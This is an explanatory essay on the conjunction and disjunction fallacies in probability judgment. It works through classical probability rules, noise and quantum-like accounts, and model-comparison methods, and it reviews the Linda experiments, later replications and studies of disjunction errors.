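# Can classical probability explain the conjunction and disjunction fallacies?

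## The rules at stake and what counts as explaining their violation

The conjunction fallacy is the judgment that "A and B" is more probable than one of the two alone. The disjunction fallacy is the judgment that "A or B" is less probable than one of the two alone. Both break elementary rules of probability, and psychologists have produced both in experiments. In the best-known case, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), most people who read a sketch of a politically active woman called Linda thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller.

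The fallacies matter to cognitive science because much of the field treats a person's degrees of belief as probabilities. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) lists such models of learning, memory, perception, language and reasoning. If beliefs are probabilities and people simply report them, neither fallacy should occur. Some researchers keep classical probability and add an assumption about how people make judgments. Others replace the classical rules with the mathematical rules of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device.

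### Events as sets of possibilities

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. Rolling a ten with two dice, to take Tversky and Kahneman's example, is the set of three outcomes 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The theory doesn't determine how probable rain is tomorrow, so two people who know different things can give different probabilities without breaking a rule. It does restrict how one person's probabilities relate to each other. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single classical distribution could produce all of them.

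Take a commuter on a winter morning. Let A be "there is frost" and B "the train is late". Between them the two events divide the possible mornings into four exclusive cases, and suppose the commuter gives them these probabilities:

| | B: train late | not B: train on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: frost** | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| **not A: no frost** | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

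The only requirements are that no cell is negative and that the four add up to one. Everything else follows by adding cells.

The probability of frost is the sum of the top row, 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. "Frost and a late train" is one of the two cells in that row, so its probability cannot exceed the row's total. This is the conjunction rule: P(A and B) is at most P(A) and, by the same argument on the left-hand column, at most P(B). *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011) derives the rule for any number of exclusive alternatives. P(A) is the sum of the probabilities of A occurring with each alternative, and since none of these is negative, none can exceed the sum.

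"Frost or a late train" covers three cells, which add up to 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.48. These cells include the whole top row and the whole left-hand column, so P(A or B) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), which is the disjunction rule. The row totals give binary complementarity. Frost and no frost are the only two possibilities, so P(A) + P(not A) = 0.20 + 0.80 = 1.

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the frost-and-late cell twice. Subtracting it once gives the addition law, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), or here 0.48 = 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.12. Because P(A or B) cannot exceed 1, the law also gives P(A and B) a lower bound of P(A) + P(B) − 1. A person who assigns 0.8 to A and 0.7 to B must, to be consistent, assign at least 0.5 to both together.

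Conditional probability is what remains after shrinking the table to the cases in which some condition holds. The probability of a late train given frost is P(A and B) / P(A) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. Without frost it is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. Weighting these two figures by how probable frost and no frost are returns the overall probability of a late train:

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not A) × P(not A) = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.40.

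This is the law of total probability. As a weighted average, P(B) has to lie somewhere between 0.35 and 0.60.

Bayes's theorem calculates P(A given B) from P(B given A). The probability of frost given a late train is P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B) = 0.60 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.30. News that the train is late raises the probability of frost from 0.20 to 0.30, and the size of this rise is how much the news confirms the hypothesis of frost. Confirmation is distinct from the resulting probability, so a hypothesis can receive a great deal of confirmation and still be improbable.

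The disjunction fallacy is the judgment that "A or B" is less probable than A or than B, which breaks the disjunction rule. It differs from the disjunction effect, in which people choose an option less often when they don't know whether something is true than when they know that it is or know that it isn't. Their rate of choosing the option when they don't know is then outside the range that the law of total probability allows.

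### Why a classical explanation has to add something

Suppose the commuter gives frost a probability of 0.20 and "frost and a late train" 0.30. The remaining cell in the top row of the table, frost with the train on time, would then have to be −0.10. The disjunction fallacy also requires a negative probability. If frost gets 0.20 and "frost or a late train" gets 0.15, the cell for a late train without frost has to be −0.05. Changing the other cells cannot fix this, whether or not frost and lateness are independent. A looser theory of belief would not help much either. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, the conjunction rule also holds in several rivals to standard probability, including belief functions and possibility theory.

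The proof assumes that the person judges the events the experimenter named, reports the probability they have in mind, and uses the same probability table for every question. Anyone who wants to keep classical probability has to give up at least one of these assumptions.

**The person answers a different question.** Someone who sees "frost" listed next to "frost and a late train" may take "frost" to mean frost with the train on time. In the table that has a probability of 0.08, against 0.12 for frost and a late train, so ranking the conjunction higher is correct. Tversky and Kahneman considered this reading of their own problems. They also considered that people might read "and" as "or", or might judge how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The conjunction rule does not apply to that last quantity. A larger share of feminist bank tellers than of all bank tellers may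 well fit Linda's description. Judging confirmation instead of probability would be another substitution of this type. All of these explanations leave the person's beliefs coherent and attribute the error to a mismatch between the question asked and the one answered. An experimenter can test for that mismatch by rewording the question or asking people what they took it to mean.

**The person holds coherent beliefs but reports them with error.** The commuter's underlying probabilities are the ones in the table, 0.20 for frost and 0.12 for frost and a late train, but each report includes a random error. The conjunction is reported as more probable than frost whenever its error exceeds the error on frost by more than 0.08, the gap between the two probabilities. The smaller the gap, the more often this will happen. Costello and Watts's *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains both fallacies along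 these lines. Its model, probability theory plus noise, traces the errors to people misreading some of the cases they recall.

**The events or conditions differ from one question to the next.** When asked about frost alone, the commuter may think of the whole winter and answer 0.20. The words "frost and a late train" may bring back one bad January, and the answer for a month like that might be 0.30. Each answer belongs to a valid table, but the tables are different, and the conjunction rule applies only to numbers within the same table.

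Veloz and Sobetska (2024), in *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, trace this point to George Boole, who worked out which combinations of relative frequencies are possible and called the resulting inequalities "conditions of possible experience". The conditions always hold when all the measurements come from the same sample, as when someone counts the red balls, the wooden balls and the red wooden balls in one urn. They can fail when the samples are too small, when measuring one thing disturbs the next, or when there is no fixed distribution of properties to measure. Veloz and Sobetska take this list from the philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky, who drew it up for quantum experiments. They argue that psychology resembles those experiments in that a person who has just answered one question may be in a different state for the next.

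Changing conditions are a plausible explanation, but they risk explaining too much. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) treat "A and B" as a yes to A followed by a yes to B. They prove that if answering a question leaves the person's state of mind unchanged, no classical model can produce the conjunction fallacy. If answering may change that state, they prove that a classical model exists for essentially any record of questions and answers in sequence, provided that later questions do not influence earlier answers. For two yes-or-no questions, the model is simple. It needs three states, "nothing asked yet", "just said yes" and "just said no", and the probabilities of moving between them are the frequencies in the data.

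So classical probability can explain the fallacies in a trivial sense. But a three-state model of that kind would have fitted just as well if people had never committed the fallacy, so it describes the results without giving a reason to expect them.

### How to judge an explanation

Roberts and Pashler make this complaint more generally in *How persuasive is a good fit?* They argue that a close fit doesn't show how many possible results a theory rules out, which readers need to know before they can count the fit in the theory's favour. We therefore first need to establish which results any account of the fallacies rules out.

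In the original version of probability theory plus noise, random error can reverse the order of two underlying probabilities at most half the time. *Surprisingly Rational* therefore puts a ceiling of 50% on the expected rate of either fallacy, a prediction that experiments could refute. Tversky and Kahneman found a rate of 85% in one version of the Linda problem, but Costello and Watts reply that experiments which control for extraneous factors typically stay within the limit. Huang and colleagues describe a further assumption, that judgments of conjunctions and disjunctions carry more noise than judgments of single events. Under this assumption, the average report for a conjunction can be higher than the average report for one of its parts, and the 50% ceiling no longer applies. The model then fits more results but rules out fewer.

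The occurrence of a fallacy is weak evidence for any particular account, since a conjunction rating can only come out above or below the rating for A. The sizes of the ratings are more informative. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) collects mean ratings from 60 experimental conditions. In 12 cases the conjunction exceeded the less probable event by more than 0.10, and in all 12 people had rated that event below 0.40 and the other above 0.70. Most of the large disjunction fallacies, from a smaller set of 18 conditions, also paired an improbable event with a probable one. When the two events had similar ratings, the violations tended to disappear. Any serious account should reproduce this pattern, but that is fairly easy to do, since a person who just averaged the two ratings, using no theory of probability, would produce it too.

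Much of the literature doesn't report enough data for even this comparison. Veloz and Sobetska went through 4,080 articles that cited the 1983 paper up to 2016. They found 272 with experiments on probability estimates, and only 37 that reported figures for A, for B and for "A and B". Many of the others gave only the percentage of people who committed the fallacy.

Richer data are harder for a coherent model to fit because a few numbers determine all of its probabilities. Three numbers determine the commuter's whole table, and with it every conjunction, disjunction and conditional probability, while three events require seven numbers. Huang and colleagues asked each participant for 78 judgments about three events, which leaves a coherent model very little freedom to fit them.

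The same tightness makes real prediction possible. In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, Busemeyer and Wang (2000) recommend estimating a model's parameters from one experimental design and then using them, unchanged, to predict the results of a different design. A researcher could fit the commuter's answers for A, B and "A and B", and then predict the answer for "A or B". If the answers were direct reports of coherent beliefs, the answer for "A or B" would have to be 0.48 by the addition law. The more familiar method, cross-validation, tests the fitted model on new data from the same design. Busemeyer and Wang object that with large samples the new data look almost exactly like the old, so an overly flexible model fits them just as easily.

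Where no new design is available, researchers usually fall back on a score that rewards fit and charges for parameters. The commonest in this literature is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n.

L is the probability that the model gives to the observed data at its best-fitting parameter values, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. *Model Comparison and the Principle of Parsimony* (Vandekerckhove, Matzke and Wagenmakers, 2014) applies the score to a memory experiment that tested whether misleading questions alter what 562 people remember of a traffic accident. A model with three parameters had a log likelihood (ln L) of −24.41, and a rival with four fit slightly better, at −23.35. The better fit lowered the rival's score by 2.12 points, but the extra parameter raised it by ln 562, or about 6.33,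 so the simpler model won by 67.82 to 72.03. The older Akaike criterion adds a flat two points per parameter, and it slightly favored the four-parameter model.

The verdict thus depends partly on how heavily each parameter is penalized. It also depends on the false assumption that every parameter adds the same flexibility. Vandekerckhove and colleagues compare two classic laws relating the physical intensity of a stimulus to how intense it feels. Both have two parameters, so BIC penalizes them equally, but Fechner's can only produce curves that level off, while Stevens's can also produce curves that steepen.

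That limitation matters here because the conjunction rule is an inequality, so a model that imposes the rule and one that does not can have the same number of parameters and differ only in the values they allow. *One Size Does Not Fit All* proposes an adapted BIC for such comparisons, which also accounts for how wide a range of parameter values each model allows, and applies it to the conjunction fallacy.

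## The Linda experiments of 1983

Tversky and Kahneman began testing the conjunction rule in 1974, and by their 1983 paper they had given dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people. They suspected that people seldom estimate a probability by working through the possibilities, and more often rely on shortcuts, or heuristics, such as how well a case fits a stereotype. A description can fit "A and B" better than A alone, so anyone who judges probability by fit will sometimes break the conjunction rule.

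### Linda and Bill

Participants read a sketch of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then read eight statements about what she does now. One is that she is a bank teller, another is that she is an active feminist, and a third is that she is both. The other five are fillers, such as that she teaches in an elementary school. A companion problem describes Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative and rather lifeless. His list includes the statements that he is an accountant, that he plays jazz for a hobby, and that he does both. The description of Bill fits accountancy but not jazz.

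To check that the sketches gave the intended impression, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates to rank the statements by how closely Linda or Bill resembled the typical member of each class. For Linda, 85% put "feminist" highest, "feminist bank teller" next and "bank teller" lowest. For Bill, 87% gave the equivalent order. These answers are not errors, because extra detail can increase resemblance even though it cannot increase probability.

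The experiments tested probability judgments with three designs. In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction and another group judges its parts, so nobody can compare them. In a direct-subtle test, the same person judges the conjunction and its parts, but within a longer list that doesn't draw attention to the overlap. A direct-transparent test removes the distractions, so it is hard to miss that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman use the term "conjunction fallacy" only for violations in direct tests and call a violation between separate groups a "conjunction error".

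Three groups took the indirect and direct-subtle tests. The naive group were undergraduates with no background in statistics. The informed group were medical students and first-year graduate students in psychology and education, all of whom had taken at least one statistics course. The sophisticated group were doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Each person ranked all eight statements about one character and, for the other character, a list containing either the conjunction or its two parts. A rank of 1 means most probable.

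| Group | Fallacy rate, Bill | Fallacy rate, Linda | Linda, direct test: mean rank of "feminist bank teller" and "bank teller" | Linda, indirect test: the same two ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 92% | 89% | 3.3 and 4.4 | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Informed | 86% | 90% | 3.0 and 4.3 | 2.9 and 3.9 |
| Sophisticated | 83% | 85% | 3.2 and 4.3 | 3.1 and 4.3 |

The similarity between the last two columns surprised Tversky and Kahneman. They had expected errors in the indirect test, but thought that people who saw "bank teller" twice in one list would notice and apply the rule. Training in statistics made no difference either.

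The average rankings by probability were nearly the same as the average rankings by resemblance, with correlations of .96 for Bill and .98 for Linda. We would expect this if people judged probability by resemblance. But the correlations are based on group averages for eight statements, and any other quantity that rises and falls with resemblance would predict the probability rankings about as well.

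### Making the overlap obvious

Tversky and Kahneman describe their next experiments as "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the conjunction rule. They first cut the list to two statements, "bank teller" and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", and asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable. 85% chose the conjunction. Rewordings meant to prevent a misreading lowered the error rate in some cases, but a majority still made the error.

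Spelling out the logic did not help much. The experimenters showed 58 students two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, while some bank tellers aren't feminists. The other was based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, and 65% preferred it.

Another group of 60 chose which statement they would bet on to win $10. A bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, and also pays if Linda is a teller but not a feminist. Even so, 56% bet on the conjunction. The psychologists suggest that the rate was lower because people pictured the case in which one bet wins and the other loses.

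The first group in the series to get the Linda problem mostly right was 64 social science graduate students who had all taken several statistics courses. They rated the two statements on a nine-point scale, and only 36% committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of untrained undergraduates given the same version. With the longer list, 85% of the doctoral students in decision science had committed it, so training seems to help people only once they have noticed that the conjunction rule applies.

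Interviews supported this. Most untrained participants had noticed that one statement included the other but had not seen why this should decide which was more probable. One accepted the rule but explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." Tversky and Kahneman compare these participants to the young children in Jean Piaget's experiments, who know that pouring water doesn't usually change its quantity but still judge that the taller glass holds more.

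### Doctors, tennis and dice

Because a character sketch invites stereotyping, Tversky and Kahneman also tested for the effect outside judgments of personality, by giving medical problems to 103 practicing internists. In one, a 55-year-old woman has a blood clot in her lungs ten days after a gallbladder operation. The doctor ranks six possibilities by how likely she is to experience them, including partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Shortness of breath is typical in such a patient, but partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five problems of this type, between 73% and 100% of the doctors ranked both symptoms together above the unusual symptom alone, with an average of 91%. When the experimenters confronted another 24 physicians with their errors, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

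A question about tennis produced a similar result. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people imagined him reaching the 1981 final and ranked four outcomes by probability. Most of them (72%) thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. People expect a champion to win, and adding the win made the lost set seem more likely.

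The dice problem has no story and does not use the word "probability". A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. Participants pick a sequence and win $25 if it comes up on successive rolls. The first option is red-green-red-red-red. The second is green-red-green-red-red-red, which is the first with an extra green in front. Every time the second comes up, so does the first. Starting from any given roll, the first has a 6 in 729 chance and the second a 4 in 729 chance. But the second has a larger share of greens, so it looks more like the output of a mostly green die.

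Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined the payoff, so the prospect of $25 did not reduce the error. An explanation worked better here than it had with Linda. When 88 other students saw an argument for each sequence, 76% endorsed the correct argument.

### Resemblance, recall and causes

Tversky and Kahneman use "representativeness" to mean how well an outcome matches a model of what produced it, such as how well a person matches a stereotype or a sequence of colors matches the die that was rolled. Representative things are often common, but not always. In one group, 65% said that it was more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than four times than to vote Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than have divorced more than four times.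 Divorcing many times is part of the stereotype because it is much more common among actresses than among other women, even if few actresses have done it.

Linda's description fits a feminist, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the option match her better. When the experimenters removed the description and said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The error therefore depends on the link between the description and the added detail. Feminism and bank telling have no such link, and if anything their stereotypes clash.

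Availability is the ease with which examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place, yet the median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the words with "n" in sixth place. Students given a minute to list such words also produced more than twice as many for the "ing" pattern, which is easier to search memory for.

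In the third type of problem, one event is a plausible cause of the other. The experimenters told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random from the men of British Columbia. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the conjunction. For another 90 students, the experimenters split the two facts between unrelated men, so the conjunction became "Mr. F. has had a heart attack and Mr. G. is over 55". The error rate fell to 29%. Each event's own probability had not changed, so the difference must come from the connection between age and heart attacks. The errors of the remaining 29% need another explanation, perhaps carelessness or an averaging of the two probabilities.

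Participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, made the same kind of error. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding a reason for an event makes a better story, but each added step can only lower the scenario's probability.

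### Why averaging isn't enough

Averaging is the simplest alternative to these explanations. Someone who gives "bank teller" 10% and "feminist" 80%, then averages them to judge the conjunction, will report 45% and commit the fallacy without thinking about stereotypes or causes. But an average cannot be higher than both of its inputs, so averaging cannot produce a double fallacy, in which the conjunction is judged more probable than either of its parts.

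Tversky and Kahneman found double fallacies with a problem about Peter, a college runner whose best time for the mile that season was 4:06. They had 96 Stanford students rank outcomes that included Peter running the mile in under 4 minutes, running the second half-mile in under 1:55, and doing both. Of these students, 76% ranked the conjunction above at least one of its parts, and 48% ranked it above both. Such a runner might break four minutes by finishing fast, so each part of the conjunction makes the other more believable.

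Random error could occasionally push an average above both its parts, but it is unlikely to do so 48% of the time. If the two parts seemed equally probable and all three judgments carried the same amount of error, the conjunction would be rated highest only a third of the time.

The two versions of the heart-attack problem combine the same pair of probabilities but produce very different error rates, so no formula that takes only those two probabilities as input, including averaging, can explain both. In another problem, people correctly judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either part, because the two hardly go together. Tversky and Kahneman allow that averaging may cause some errors, especially when the problem states the probabilities as numbers.

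### When an error counts as a fallacy

A wrong answer may show only that the participant and the experimenter misunderstood each other. Tversky and Kahneman call a judgment a fallacy if most of the people who make it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that the error was not trivial and they would probably have repeated it in similar problems, that it was conceptual, not merely verbal or technical, and that they should have known the right answer or how to find it. People who have misread a question, by contrast, tend to protest that they knew the answer all along.

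One of their earlier problems fell into the gray area. Most people had judged a description more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. Taken literally, this breaks the rule, but in ordinary speech "teacher" may leave out those who teach gym, much as "animal" often leaves out insects. The later problems use better-defined classes for this reason. The physicians' dismay fits the definition of a fallacy well. For most of the other problems, the evidence is a general report of what people said in discussions afterwards, which is weaker support than a count of how many accepted each point.

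Tversky and Kahneman also say that they constructed their problems to elicit conjunction errors, and that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common such errors are. The 85% for Linda therefore does not show how often people break the rule in daily life. They think the underlying tendency, to overrate what is representative or easy to recall, is probably much more common than outright violations. They also reject the idea that people hold coherent beliefs which error then distorts, and write that "incoherence is more than skin deep". Costello and Watts take the opposite view in their noise model, published decades later.

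### Later replications

The Linda effect is easy to reproduce. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave the problem to 2,058 Americans recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. On a six-point scale, one group gave "bank teller" an average rating of 2.43, and another gave "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" 3.38. When the same people answered again about three weeks later, the averages were 2.52 and 3.35.

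The effect does not occur with every similar character. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and, in a separate group, 18.8 for people who were both bank tellers and feminists. They also described James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The average was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for people who were both Republicans and artists, so there was no conjunction error. The added detail may have been too weak, since participants expected 58 feminists among 100 people like Linda but only 36 artists among 100 people like James.

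Results from Shanghai also suggest that the fallacy occurs only when the added detail is much more probable than the other part. Lu (2015), in *Is experiential-intuitive cognitive style more inclined to err on conjunction fallacy*, had 104 students estimate probabilities for Linda. The average estimates were 13% for bank teller, 78% for feminist and 30% for both. Another group judged two probable statements, that she was an avid reader and that she was a feminist. Their estimates averaged 72% for each statement and 67% for both, which is consistent with the conjunction rule.

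The fallacy recurs in later experiments, but its rate varies considerably. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the two-option version with students in California. Of the 86 who answered alone and without a reward for accuracy, 58% chose the conjunction, compared with 85% in 1983. Costello and Watts's original model has a ceiling of 50%. Chance could explain exceeding that ceiling with 58% of 86 people, but not with 85% of 142. Deleting the word "single" from Linda's description lowered the rate further, to 36%.

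Charness and colleagues also offered some students $4 for the correct answer, and the error rate among those working alone fell to 33%. In groups of three who could talk it over, it was 26% without the reward and 10% with it. They conclude that the fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics". That seems too strong, since a third of those who worked alone with money at stake still got it wrong. Offering a reward for the correct answer also revealed that one existed, which may have mattered as much as the $4 to anyone who thought the experimenter wanted an opinion.

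Paying participants improves their answers only slightly. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that correct answers rose from an average of 45% without incentives to 55% with them. Larger payments did not work better than smaller ones.

*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports the lowest recent rates for the original characters. When 82 British undergraduates rated the statements from 0 to 100, 37% committed the fallacy for Linda and 34% for Bill. People who give ratings can avoid the fallacy by giving both statements the same number, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Ties can't fully explain the low rates, though, since 82% of respondents committed the fallacy on the nine-point scale in 1983.

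Other researchers have looked for the fallacy in tasks that don't involve judging someone's personality. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues showed people videos of physical scenes and asked what would happen next. Participants consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. However, *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, a conference abstract, reports that 41 participants who learned which features of abstract visual patterns were typical rarely made conjunction errors. Making a feature more or less representative had no significant effect on the error rate, though with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

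Marshall and Meins tested representativeness with a game of drawing poker chips from bags. In one version, a single player had 30 winning chips out of 120, a 25% chance of winning. In the opposing team of two, one player had the same odds and the other had 90 winning chips out of 120, but both had to draw a winning chip, so the team's chance was 19%. Sixty percent of the students judged the team more likely to win. Only 20% did so when the single player had the 90 winning chips, and 27% and 30% did so in the two versions where all three players had equal odds.

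Marshall and Meins treat a high chance of winning as "representative", which stretches the term far beyond Linda's resemblance to a feminist. Averaging explains the pattern more directly. The mean of 25% and 75% is 50%, which is above a single player's 25% and below a single player's 75%. When everyone has the same odds, the average equals a single player's odds. The 1983 paper had allowed that people might average in problems like this, where the probabilities are given as numbers.

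Students who made more errors with the chips also tended to make more with the character sketches, but the correlation was only 0.24. In a later study with 76 adults, thinking aloud reduced errors with the sketches but left errors with the chips unchanged.

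## Experiments on the disjunction fallacy

The conjunction and disjunction rules are special cases of the extension rule, that no set can be more probable than one that contains it. Mathematically, the two fallacies are therefore the same mistake. Every bank teller either is a feminist or isn't, so one could even call the Linda error a disjunction fallacy. The fallacies differ psychologically in which set people have to put together. "Feminist bank teller" clearly combines two ideas, but few people think of "bank teller" as combining tellers who are feminists with tellers who aren't.

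### Nested categories

Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993), in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*, looked for the same error in cases where the combined category is the larger one. Participants read short descriptions of a case and ranked seven categories it might belong to. The lists included pairs in which one category contained the other, such as Brazil and South American country, or physics and natural science. The broad category is a union of narrower ones (a South American country is Brazil or Argentina or Chile, and so on), so Bar-Hillel and Neter call the error a disjunction fallacy.

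Four groups each ranked the categories by a different criterion. The first group ranked them by how probable it was that the case belonged to each, and the second by how willing they would be to bet on it. Ranking Brazil above South American country is an error by either criterion, as was the corresponding choice in the bets on Linda. The third group ranked the categories by how inclined they were to predict each one. Ranking Brazil higher can be reasonable here because it is a more informative prediction, though a riskier one. The fourth group ranked the categories by how suitable the case was for each, and no formal rule governs suitability.

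Participants ranked the narrow category above the broad one equally often on all four criteria. If they had distinguished probability from suitability, the first two groups should have given this ranking less often. Misunderstanding the word "probability" can't explain the result either, because the betting group made the error just as often. Bar-Hillel and Neter conclude that people judged by representativeness. The matching rankings suggest that all four groups relied on the same impression of how well the case fitted each category, but they don't show how people formed that impression.

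A broad category differs from an explicit "A or B" in two ways. It doesn't list its members, so people have to remember that Brazil is in South America before they can apply the rule, whereas anyone who reads "Switzerland or Austria" can see that Switzerland is included. A broad category also has its own stereotype. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* cites a photograph of an Alpine scene that people judged more likely to be from Switzerland than from Europe. The photograph may well look more typically Swiss than typically European.

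### Explicit statements with "or"

In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) tested explicit disjunctions. In their first study, 101 people ranked four statements by probability: A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". In one problem, A was that American car companies would raise their average prices by at least $25, and B was that the Detroit Tigers would finish the baseball season with a better record than the Cleveland Indians. Depending on the problem, 55% to 73% of participants ranked "A or B" below at least one of its parts.

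These rates are less impressive than they look, because someone who ranked A, B and "A or B" at random would put "A or B" first only a third of the time, and so would commit the fallacy 67% of the time. The first study shows that many people did not apply the disjunction rule, but gives little evidence of what they did instead.

The second study is more informative. Carlson and Yates gave 174 students three problems that each joined two unrelated events, such as Bo Derek winning an Oscar for her next film and the Soviet Union keeping its troops in Afghanistan for the rest of the year. They replaced "A and B" in the list with a second "or" statement, in case the conjunction had distracted people. Afterwards, the students said whether they thought each event was more likely to happen or not to happen. Pooling the three problems gives the following results:

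| How the student saw the two events | Rankings | No fallacy | "A or B" below one part | "A or B" below both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 163 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 201 | 14% | 67% | 19% |
| Both unlikely | 158 | 16% | 51% | 32% |
| Random ordering, for comparison | – | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The overall error rate was 83%, well above the 67% expected from random ordering. When one event was likely and the other unlikely, two-thirds of the rankings put "A or B" between them, twice the random rate. Carlson and Yates had predicted this on the theory that people judge the likelihood of "A or B" by averaging the likelihoods of A and B. They suggest that averaging seems natural because the word "or" implies a compromise.

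Averaging cannot produce double fallacies, in which "A or B" is ranked below both of its parts, yet these made up 27% of all rankings. Carlson and Yates point out that the students had to put the statements in order even if they thought them equally probable, which would make some orderings random. Equal probabilities are more likely when both events are likely or both are unlikely, and double fallacies were more common in those cases. The 19% rate when one event was likely and the other unlikely is harder to explain this way. Carlson and Yates accept that their model doesn't fit all the data and that people probably use several methods.

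The ban on ties may also have inflated the error rate, since judging "A or B" to be exactly as probable as its more likely part breaks no rule of probability. An earlier study by Biela, which Carlson and Yates cite, found that people often gave the two the same probability.

Carlson and Yates also considered whether people take "A or B" to mean "A or B, but not both". Suppose two independent events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. The probability that exactly one of them happens is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so a person who read "or" this way would be right to rank the statement below both of its parts. To test this, they used the wording "A or B, or both" in one of the four questionnaires. This made no detectable difference to the pattern of errors, but only some of the students saw that questionnaire, so the study could have missed a small effect.

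The results for unlikely events are stronger evidence against this misreading. If the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one event happens is again 0.26, but now that is higher than either probability. People who read "or" as excluding "both" should therefore have ranked "A or B" first when both events seemed unlikely. Instead, 84% of these rankings contained a fallacy.

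Representativeness is not a promising explanation here either. The students had no character sketch to compare the statements with, and Bo Derek's Oscar and the Soviet army don't belong to any common stereotype.

### Four ratings of Linda

Rankings show the order of people's judgments but not the distances between them. Morier and Borgida (1984), in *The conjunction fallacy*, a study of whether researchers could reduce the error by clearing up misunderstandings, obtained ratings for all four statements about Linda. *Quantum Probability Explanations* gives the means, each based on 64 ratings:

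| Statement | Mean rating | Coherent range, given the ratings for "feminist" and "bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 | – |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 | – |

The mean ratings show both fallacies. "Feminist and bank teller" was rated 0.10 higher than "bank teller", and "feminist or bank teller" was rated 0.23 lower than "feminist". Averaging cannot have created these errors, because the averages of coherent ratings are also coherent. At least some people must have committed each fallacy, but we cannot tell from the means how many did, or whether the same people committed both.

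The addition-law test gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.13,

where coherent probabilities would give zero. The 0.13 is also the difference between the sizes of the two fallacies, 0.23 − 0.10. This is no coincidence. Rearranging the sum gives

[P(A) − P(A or B)] − [P(A and B) − P(B)],

which is the size of the disjunction fallacy minus the size of the conjunction fallacy. If people's average ratings obeyed the addition law, the two fallacies would always be equally large. A model that assumes the law holds for average ratings could match either of the Linda fallacies, but not both at once.

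The original noise model makes this assumption. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, show that the model's expected value for the sum is zero, and report an average very close to zero in their own experiments. The 0.13 for Linda could be partly due to chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the means came from four separate groups, the standard error of the sum would be about 0.06, and 0.13 would be about two standard errors from zero. That would be moderate evidence against the law for this problem, and weak evidence about people's judgments in general.

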